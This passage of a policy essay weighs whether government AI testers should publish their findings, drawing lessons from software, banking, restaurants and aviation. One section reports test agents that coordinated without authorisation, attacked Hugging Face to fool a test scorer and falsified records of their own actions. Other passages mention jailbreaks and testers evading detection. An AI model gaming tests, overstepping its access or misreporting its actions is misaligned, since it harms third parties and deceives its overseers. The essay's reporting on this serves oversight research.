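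Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but still asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its work "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This seems a reasonable reading of what the security concerns support, because officials can protect an intelligence source by removing the passages that would expose it and can usually still publish the overall result.

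In practice, officials have also kept unclassified material secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to give details of the voluntary testing framework only to participating companies, although the order did not classify it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later refused to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials might argue that readers could work out classified thresholds from unclassified rules. That would justify removing some passages, but it is hard to see how it would justify withholding the whole framework.

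Classification can also hinder repair. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might involve national security.

### Results that mislead

Early test results can be wrong, and people may read too much into them. AISI considers the science "too nascent" to certify that a model is safe. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and its human experts usually test each scenario only once. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that resembles the final model. A company that chose a product because of such a result might be relying on a weak test of a slightly different model.

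AISI presented these points as limits on what its tests can show, not as reasons to withhold results, so the argument for confidentiality is only implied. The argument that a result might unfairly move a company's share price is even harder to attribute to anyone. The "commercial" sensitivities Narayan mentioned may include this concern, but the minister did not say so.

But buyers and investors will keep making decisions while the science improves. Without the government's results, they will rely more on the developer's own scores, which may be just as preliminary and come from a company with a financial interest in looking good. Secrecy is also a poor way to protect markets, because company insiders may learn an important result while ordinary shareholders do not. It would be better for testers to check the result, confirm that it applies to the version on sale, and publish it with a clear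 account of the uncertainty.

### Delay, redaction or permanent silence

Testers can keep a finding confidential by delaying publication, redacting sensitive details, or never publishing it. The arguments for confidentiality support these three options to different degrees.

| Reason for confidentiality | What it can justify | When it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use an open flaw | Delay, and removal of attack instructions | After a repair that testers have checked, or at a deadline |
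| Developers allow deeper access | Removal of trade secrets and staff members' remarks, with a short delay for the company to check the facts | When the information is no longer sensitive |
| Testers could lose access | Possibly permanent silence | If testers gain a legal right of access, or developers tolerate publication |
| Developers could train models on the tests | Removal of questions and methods | When testers replace the questions |
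| Tests draw on classified knowledge | Removal of anything that exposes the intelligence, perhaps for decades | When the government declassifies it |
| Early results could mislead | Delay | When testers have checked the result on the released model |

Most of these reasons justify permanent silence only if redaction would fail. Redaction could fail if even a one-sentence warning would point criminals to a flaw that nobody can fix, or would reveal an intelligence source. Such cases probably exist, but testers would have to justify silence for each finding separately.

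Redacting technical details may not stop a developer from withdrawing access, because the developer may object to the embarrassment. The fear of losing access could therefore justify hiding a finding forever, even if publishing it would endanger nobody, so this argument needs the strongest evidence that developers would withdraw.

Even then, testers could take the minimal option that Charnock and colleagues describe, which is to name the developer and give the purpose and dates of the review but publish no findings. Narayan's answer in January 2026 gave less information than that.

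## What can lawmakers, buyers and researchers not do when findings stay unpublished?

In January 2026, an MP asked which models AISI had received, and the minister declined to answer. Parliament therefore has to decide whether to give AISI a legal right of access without knowing whether developers already hand over every important model. If they do, the law would add little, but if one of them regularly refuses, the case for it is strong.

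### Legislators

Lawmakers also need to know what companies do with the results. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with jailbreaks it planned to fix later, which outsiders know only because OpenAI disclosed it. A legislator considering whether to require developers to repair certain flaws before launch would want to know how often other companies launch models with known flaws and how long the repairs take. CAISI's unpublished evaluations might help answer those questions.

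Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, makes a similar complaint about Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber assessments. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She accepts that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but Congress could still be told how many models crossed the threshold.

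Some laws depend on companies' own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

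Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. Government test results would be evidence of behaviour. If a company promises "robust" safeguards and AISI breaks them in six hours, a regulator can at least ask the company whether that meets its promise.

Officials could learn unpublished findings through private briefings, which are enough for some decisions. A minister can warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack without publishing the test that revealed it. Briefings work less well for legislation, because a member who has seen a classified result can't cite it in debate, and colleagues who haven't seen it can't check her interpretation. Briefings also reach few people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and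 a briefing in Washington would not inform them. The report, which California's governor requested, recommended more openness about pre-deployment testing so that consumers and future policymakers could make better decisions.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

A bank that wants an AI agent has to decide which one to buy and how much access to give it. Anonymous results are little help with the first decision. The business magazine Raconteur reported that AISI had evaluated 22 unnamed models and that every one was vulnerable to jailbreaks. A buyer can conclude from this that all models need watching, but can't tell which is safest. FAR.AI's ranking is more useful because it names the models.

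Raconteur advised firms in regulated industries to do their own stress tests and red-teaming. A large bank can afford to, but a small clinic probably can't. Even the bank may be repeating work that a government team has already done with better access to the model.

In its letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) also praised CAISI for publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because businesses could then avoid unsafe products. A business choosing between two American models needs the same kind of information.

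Customers also need information to decide how to respond when something goes wrong. After the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that had built products on it had to decide whether to wait or switch to another supplier. Their decision depended on how serious the jailbreak was, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. In the PBS interview *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter said that few specifics were known. Hickok predicts that very few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on models that "can be unplugged overnight". She offers no survey, but a foreign buyer would understandably want to know the reason for a shutdown.

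Unpublished findings make it harder for insurers to price AI risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI incident costs a company $1 million, and that the chance of one each year is 1% for customers using a well-protected model and 4% for customers using a poorly protected one. An insurer that could tell the models apart would have to charge about $10,000 and $40,000 to cover its expected losses. If it can't tell them apart and has equal numbers of each customer, it has to charge everyone about $25,000. Customers using the safer model then pay $15,000 too much, the others pay $15,000 too little, and nobody gets a cheaper policy by choosing the safer model.

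Investors can make a similar mistake and overpay for shares. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which a company's shares can trade for more than its expected cash flows justify when investors don't know whether its managers have private information. Someone buying shares in an AI developer may be in this position, since the managers could have received a bad test result without investors knowing.

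### Researchers and rival developers

Researchers have to decide which tests to trust and which to improve. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that developers could game many of the safety evaluations then in use, and that good results didn't necessarily predict how a model would behave in the real world. Academic researchers can't check the classified tests for these faults. Hickok notes that they also can't learn what threshold the National Security Agency uses under the June order, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently.

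A rival developer has to decide, more urgently, whether to check its own product for the same flaw. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers hid harmful exchanges from its standard detection methods. Any company using similar methods would want to know about the weakness.

CAISI could privately warn the other developers it has agreements with, but this would miss many smaller companies, and a useful warning might reveal the first company's defences to its competitors. Small developers already miss out on information about the government's testing framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the official briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules.

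### What a published inquiry added

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their published report gives a good idea of what outsiders can learn from findings that a company could have kept to itself, although the researchers were not government testers and were studying a past incident.

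Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The most useful finding was probably the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the cybersecurity test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. News reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent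 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Another developer that thought the agents were trying to get the answers might only guard the answers better. If it read the inquiry, it would also have reason to remove impossible tasks from its tests and to check whether agents were falsifying the records of their own actions. The researchers found such falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

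Buyers also learned which models were involved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. But in a summary of the full inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

Without these reports, outsiders might never have heard of the prototype. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what companies should disclose about the models they use internally. They think companies could usually publish summaries safely and give the sensitive details to regulators.

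Publication also let readers check the methods, which nobody outside government can do when a test is secret. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could object because the researchers had named the model and described a case in which an AI agent's analysis was substantially misleading.

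However, OpenAI kept a lot of control over the inquiry. It limited the researchers to seven questions, set the dates they could cover, and could remove any non-public information. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. The researchers said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. OpenAI also published its own report, which disclosed that the company had learned of the breach about a week afterwards. But Forlini noticed that this report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

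Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Fear of losing access can evidently influence what investigators publish, as well as whether they publish.

OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the researchers back twice, knowing they would publish. This is some evidence that developers will give deep access to researchers who haven't promised to keep their findings private. The evidence is weaker because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had a reputation to repair.

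### Does quiet repair reward weak safeguards?

If government experts find a company's flaws for free and nobody else hears about them, the company pays little for submitting a weak product.

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on better safeguards and avoid 10 flaws that government testers would otherwise find. Each flaw costs $200,000 to fix. Under private repair, the developer would pay $2 million to fix all 10, so it would save money by skipping the better safeguards and waiting for the government's list of flaws. If publication also cost the developer $400,000 in lost sales for each flaw, the 10 flaws would cost $6 million, and the better safeguards would be worth buying.

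Leaving findings unpublished matters more because testers don't catch everything. They often have only a few weeks, and a company that relies on them to find its mistakes will probably release models with more of the mistakes they miss.

Developers have other reasons to avoid flaws. Criminals might find them first, customers might leave after an attack, and the government might restrict the product, as it did with Fable 5. Publishing findings would add to these pressures, but it is uncertain by how much. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But they also found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without a clear justification, even though anyone could read the old and new versions.

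Publication could also discourage companies from cooperating, because a company that expects an embarrassing report can refuse a voluntary test. The public would then read about the flaws of the companies that cooperated and might assume that the others had none. This is a serious problem with publishing everything under the present agreements, and the best argument for combining publication with a legal right of access.

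### Would good developers publish anyway?

Someone who favours private repair could reply that the testers don't need to publish, because developers with good results will announce them and buyers can draw their own conclusions about the developers that stay silent. Economists worked out a version of this argument around 1980.

Suppose three models have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each developer has a government report of its model's score, which it can publish or withhold but not falsify. Buyers know all of this, but not which model has which score.

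1. If all three developers stay silent, buyers expect each model to have the average score, 60. The developer with the 90 therefore gains by publishing.
2. The two silent models now have an average of 45, so the developer with the 60 publishes too.
3. Only one developer is still silent, and buyers can work out that its score is 30.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it can happen even with a single seller. If buyers know that a seller has counted the apples in an unlabelled box, they will assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" on the label. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but can't lie. The customer assumes that any hidden fact is bad, so the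 salesman does best by telling everything.

This argument that buyers lose little when the government doesn't publish its findings depends on several conditions that AI testing mostly fails to meet.

**Buyers have to know who has a report.** Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that unravelling can stop early when some companies may have nothing to disclose, because silence then has an innocent explanation. Suppose there are six developers, two each with scores of 90, 60 and 30, and the government has tested one from each pair. Buyers know that it tested half of the developers but not which ones. The tested developers with 90 and 60 publish. The tested developer with 30 stays silent, and so do the three untested developers, whose models would have scored 90, 60 and 30. The average for the four silent developers is 52.5, so buyers treat the tested model that scored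 30 as nearly as good as the one with a published 60.

In this example, the government could expose the bad result without publishing any scores. If it named the three developers it had tested, buyers would know that the silent one had scored 30. More realistic models give similar results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that a company discloses more when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. Banerjee and colleagues found that public information can also lead companies to disclose more. The British government's refusal to say which models AISI has received may therefore hide information about test results as well as the models' names.

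Buyers can learn something from a developer's silence only if the developer is free to publish. If results are classified, even a developer with an excellent score can't announce it. Hickok suggests that developers without security clearances may not even know their own results.

**Buyers have to know what the developer left out.** In Milgrom's basic model, the salesman can in effect prove that he has reported everything he knows. OpenAI's account of AISI's vulnerability reports offers no such proof, because it describes only some of the repairs. Milgrom also considered a customer who has time for only a few facts, and found that the salesman can then do best by reporting the most favourable ones. That customer knows how many facts there are and allows for the selection, but someone reading a company's blog post usually doesn't know how many test results the company could have chosen from.

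Grossman's argument depends on buyers being able to check the seller's claim, as they can with the weight of a diamond. He contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. OpenAI said that AISI thought OpenAI's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger. That statement is closer to the doctor's claim, since buyers would need AISI to confirm it.

**Everyone has to agree on what a good result is.** A company may prefer to stay silent when it doesn't know what its audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. This matters less for safeguards, because almost everyone wants them to be strong. But a high score on a cyberattack test might attract a security firm and alarm a regulator, so a developer could reasonably decide not to mention it.

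Sellers in many other markets also keep quiet about quality. In theory they should disclose it, because buyers would assume the worst of any seller who stayed silent. Why this often fails to happen is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. One answer is that buyers trust silent sellers too much.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, and the guesser should treat silence as a 1.

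Players nearly always revealed the highest numbers, but some hid the middling ones. Hiding them helped, because the guessers assumed that hidden numbers were higher than they were. The guessers improved when they learned the true number immediately after every round, but much more slowly when the feedback was less direct. A hospital that buys a poorly protected AI model may get no feedback for years. If someone attacks the model, the hospital may never find out whether government testers already knew about the flaw.

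Some members of the public would misread preliminary test results, but people also misread silence. In this experiment, they consistently did so in favour of the player who was hiding something.

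## What do software, banking, food and aviation show?

Software security, banking, restaurant hygiene and aviation are closer to AI testing than a laboratory game about secret numbers is. In all four fields, someone finds faults in a product or a company and has to decide whom to tell, and researchers have measured some of what happened next.

### Software: private reports with a deadline

The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or project that maintains the software, then publishes it after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

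In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded US body that handles reports of software flaws, adopted a 45-day deadline for making flaws public. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits it to publishing at that point whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. Its guidance also allows early publication when a vendor doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists, so a vendor gains nothing by stonewalling. When the rule began, Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, meaning code that shows how to attack a flaw.

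Economists say a deadline might help because customers bear much of the cost when criminals attack a flaw, so a vendor left to itself tends to patch more slowly than would be best for everyone. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu use a model to show how a public body that controls only the length of the secret period can influence the vendor.

The best-known test of this idea is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public knew about them. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis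 of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

The 2006 version also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers thought that CERT/CC's stronger communication with vendors and the quality of its analysis might explain this. If so, a good working relationship and the prospect of publication both speed up repairs, and CERT/CC had both.

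Flaws were not chosen for publication at random, so the public ones may have differed from the private ones in ways that also affected how fast vendors fixed them. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, plotted the study's data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that the simple curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Arora and colleagues adjusted for differences such as severity, which a simple plot does not do. If people tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws first, private reporting will seem to bring faster patches than it does. But the study's result depends on those adjustments, and the data are more than twenty years old.

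A faster patch also does not necessarily mean less harm, because disclosing a flaw can bring more attacks. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were still secret, and found 18 such flaws. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not kept them from criminals. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The sample is small and includes only flaws that attackers already knew.

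### Shorter deadlines

For years many researchers gave vendors 90 days. AI is now pushing the deadline down, because it helps both attackers and defenders find flaws.

Project Zero, Google's team that finds serious flaws in widely used software, previously allowed 90 days for a repair and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that the team would immediately drop the extra 30 days and publish 90 days after the report. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich's main reasons were that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw independently, and that attackers can use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Extra time after the patch so gives users "a false sense of secrecy".

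Anthropic, which looks for flaws in other people's software, will make a similar change in January 2027. It will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised some good objections. Cutting the deadline immediately could expose users while vendors were still improving their repair processes. Vendors might rush to fix flaws that had a deadline and neglect worse flaws that didn't. Some might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change, and it still makes rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips.

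Only one of Project Zero's two reasons, the risk of independent discovery, applies fully to AI models. When a company changes a safeguard on its own servers, attackers can't download and study the repair, so a repaired jailbreak is harder to reconstruct than a patched software flaw. But other people are at least as likely to discover a jailbreak independently as they are a software flaw, so a secret jailbreak may not stay secret for long. Anyone with an account can attack a public model, and others can build tools like the automated system that the government testers built to strengthen jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

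### When private reports outrun repairs

A private report does little good if nobody has time to act on it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. The project has produced far more reports than repairs.

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck found just 15 new fixes since early September.

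The true number of patched flaws is probably higher than VulnCheck's count. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) listed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. The German site KIberblick said the counts differed because VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counted every flaw for which maintainers had released a patch. In May, the dashboard had listed only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as patched, or 6% (quoted in Openwall, 2026). In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws. Repairs were speeding up, but more than 4,400 reported flaws still had no known patch.

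Many of those reports may not describe anything dangerous. More than 3,000 went to maintainers without an independent check. When VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They had rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but these figures suggest that checking reports carefully before sending them saves recipients a lot of work.

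The 12% repair rate is a poor guide to how many flaws OpenAI or Google would fix, because AI developers are better equipped to make repairs than most of these maintainers, some of whom are volunteers. AI developers have large paid teams, and OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent shows how fast such a team can work. Large companies in Glasswing have also fixed their own software quickly. Anthropic noted that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

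Glasswing is still a useful comparison because outsiders can count its backlog. When Anthropic commits a finding to the ledger, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but any later change to the report would change the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the status and severity appear once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name when the disclosure window closes. Readers can then check that the published report matches the original. Nobody outside government can do a similar count for CAISI's evaluations.

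The ledger also shows that a finder can fail to enforce a deadline it sets for itself. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had remained unpublished past its own 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

### Banking: secret ratings and published stress tests

American bank supervisors share some findings only with the bank and publish others. Examiners give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating, from 1 (best) to 5, for its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank's board learns the rating but may not publish it. Since 2009, the Federal Reserve has published results from stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession.

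Supervisors keep the ratings secret mainly to prevent bank runs. Depositors who read that a bank is weak may withdraw their money and cause a failure that supervisors could have prevented. But secrecy also keeps useful information from investors. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001), in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, compared confidential ratings with the prices of banks' bonds. The examiners had found information about the banks' safety that took several months to show up in the prices.

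The Federal Reserve published its first stress test in May 2009, during a banking crisis, when a run was a serious possibility. It named the 19 large banks it had tested and announced that 10 needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) compared each bank's share price around the announcement with the price that wider market movements would predict. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse when the shortfall was larger than investors had expected. The paper concluded that the information helped calm the panic.

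That is some support for publication, but it comes from one test of 19 banks, and share prices can't show whether the banks became safer. The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, so investors knew that any published shortfall would be filled. They would have no such assurance about a published AI flaw with no known repair.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied later tests as well in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. Good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average, so they measured the size of share-price movements regardless of direction. Prices moved more than usual when the results came out, and people traded more. Riskier banks seemed more affected.

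Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, set out four ways in which publication could do harm:

- Banks protect one another by lending to those that run short of cash. If everyone knows which bank is weak, the others may stop lending to it.
- Managers may choose investments that look good in the test instead of those that are best for the bank.
- Investors may overreact to a public result because each of them knows that all the others have seen it.
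- Traders may do less research of their own, leaving supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

They still thought publication did more good than harm because it promotes financial stability. Flannery and colleagues found no evidence of the fourth harm, since financial analysts covered the tested banks as much as before.

The first harm has no close equivalent in AI. A bank can fail because its customers leave, but losing customers doesn't make an AI model more dangerous. The secrecy of CAMELS ratings is therefore weak support for keeping AI findings secret. The second harm does apply to AI tests that developers know in advance. For years the Federal Reserve dealt with it by publishing each bank's results but not the full details of the models that produced them.

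A reassuring result from a test that is too easy can leave readers worse informed than no result would. In July 2010 European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. By November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of losses at the country's banks.

### Restaurants: what a grade in the window did

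In January 1998, Los Angeles County, which had inspected restaurants for years, began giving each one a card with a grade of A, B or C. Many of the county's cities required owners to put the card in the window. Inspectors could already order repairs, so the change comes close to a test of what publicity adds to private inspection.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant grade cards using the different dates on which cities in Los Angeles County made displaying them compulsory. Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Customers responded to the grades, with revenue rising 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't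 explain the whole drop, so the restaurants must have become cleaner.

The study became a standard example of the benefits of disclosure, but its most important result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended, which made the cards look effective. The same analysis also showed this "effect" in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

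Higher inspection scores are not conclusive either, since inspectors may mark more generously when a low grade would cost the owner money. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score was a poor guide to its score at the next inspection.

There is still evidence that customers react to a simple, prominent restaurant grade and that owners want a good one, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is now weak. A letter grade for AI models would probably attract buyers' attention too. However, testers who depend on a developer for access to its next model would feel more pressure to grade generously than a restaurant inspector, who can walk in unannounced. A specific result, such as the hours an expert needed to break a safeguard, would be harder to inflate.

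### Aviation: confidential reports and public investigations

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

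Private repair worked as intended within United but did nothing for TWA. The accident helped persuade the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near-misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes details that could identify the people or airlines involved and puts many of the reports in a public database. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

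NASA's aviation safety reporting system keeps its sources confidential but publishes the lessons from their reports. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report. Voluntary AI testing has the same weakness.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes detailed reports that name the airline and the aircraft. The airline and manufacturer supply experts to the investigation, but the board decides what to conclude. The board may publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation, but the law forbids it to release the recording.

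*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to study how US airlines' accident records changed after earlier accidents and near-misses. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear warning signs. These results support sharing lessons between competitors. However, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the published investigations, because an accident also frightens managers and leads to news coverage and new rules.

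### Four differences that matter for AI

The same policy can work well in one field and badly in another, depending on what readers can do with the information and what power the inspector has. AI testing needs two rows in the table because a jailbreak and a dangerous ability require different responses.

| Field | Does a fix exist? | Can the inspector compel access? | Can readers act on the result? | Does publication help attackers? |
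|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Usually a patch, though it may come late | No need, since researchers can obtain released software themselves | Yes, by patching or switching off a feature | Yes, especially before users patch |
| Banks | Often, by raising capital or cutting risk | Yes | Yes, but depositors may start a run | Rarely |
| Restaurants | Yes, usually quickly | Yes | Yes, by eating elsewhere | No |
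| Aviation | Usually, through training, procedures or design | Yes for accidents, no for voluntary reports | Mostly airlines, pilots and regulators | Rarely |
| AI vulnerability findings | Often, but similar jailbreaks may still work | No | Buyers, other developers and lawmakers can | Yes, if the report explains an open flaw |
| AI capability findings | Often there is nothing to patch | No | Defenders, buyers and lawmakers can | Little, if testers leave out their methods |

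The software practice of reporting a flaw privately first and publicly later suits flaws in models that a company runs on its own servers, but it works badly for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't suit findings about a model's capabilities. Waiting 90 days for a repair makes little sense when nobody is going to make one, and a hospital preparing for a new kind of cyberattack would lose three months.

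Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes, and similar protection would suit an engineer who tells a tester about a worrying shortcut. It is less relevant to the tester's own findings, which don't depend on anyone's confession. Removing the company's name would also be a bigger loss in AI than it is in aviation. A pilot can learn from a near-miss without knowing which airline was involved, and an AI developer could learn from a rival's flaw in the same way, but AI buyers need to know whose model has the flaw.

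Banking's division between measurements and judgements is also useful for AI testing. Bank supervisors publish how a bank's capital would hold up in a recession but keep their opinion of its managers private. Testers could publish what a model did in a test but not their impressions of the developer's staff.

None of these fields shows how a company behaves when it can turn away an inspector who publishes bad news about it by name. Banks can't refuse the Federal Reserve, restaurants can't refuse the health department, and airlines must cooperate with accident investigators. Project Zero can't compel vendors to cooperate, but they can't stop it from examining software already on sale. Once a model is public, AISI and CAISI could likewise test the ordinary version as any customer can. They need the developer's consent to test a model before release, or to run any test that needs a model without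 its safeguards.

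## What happened when testers published, and when they stopped?

AISI has published reports on named American models since 2024, and their developers could have refused further testing after each report. If critical reports led companies to deny testers access, some sign of it should have appeared by now. The US government has been trying the opposite policy since June 2026, when officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

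### The joint reports of 2024

In autumn 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks later. According to the report, they tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and then tried to break its safeguards.

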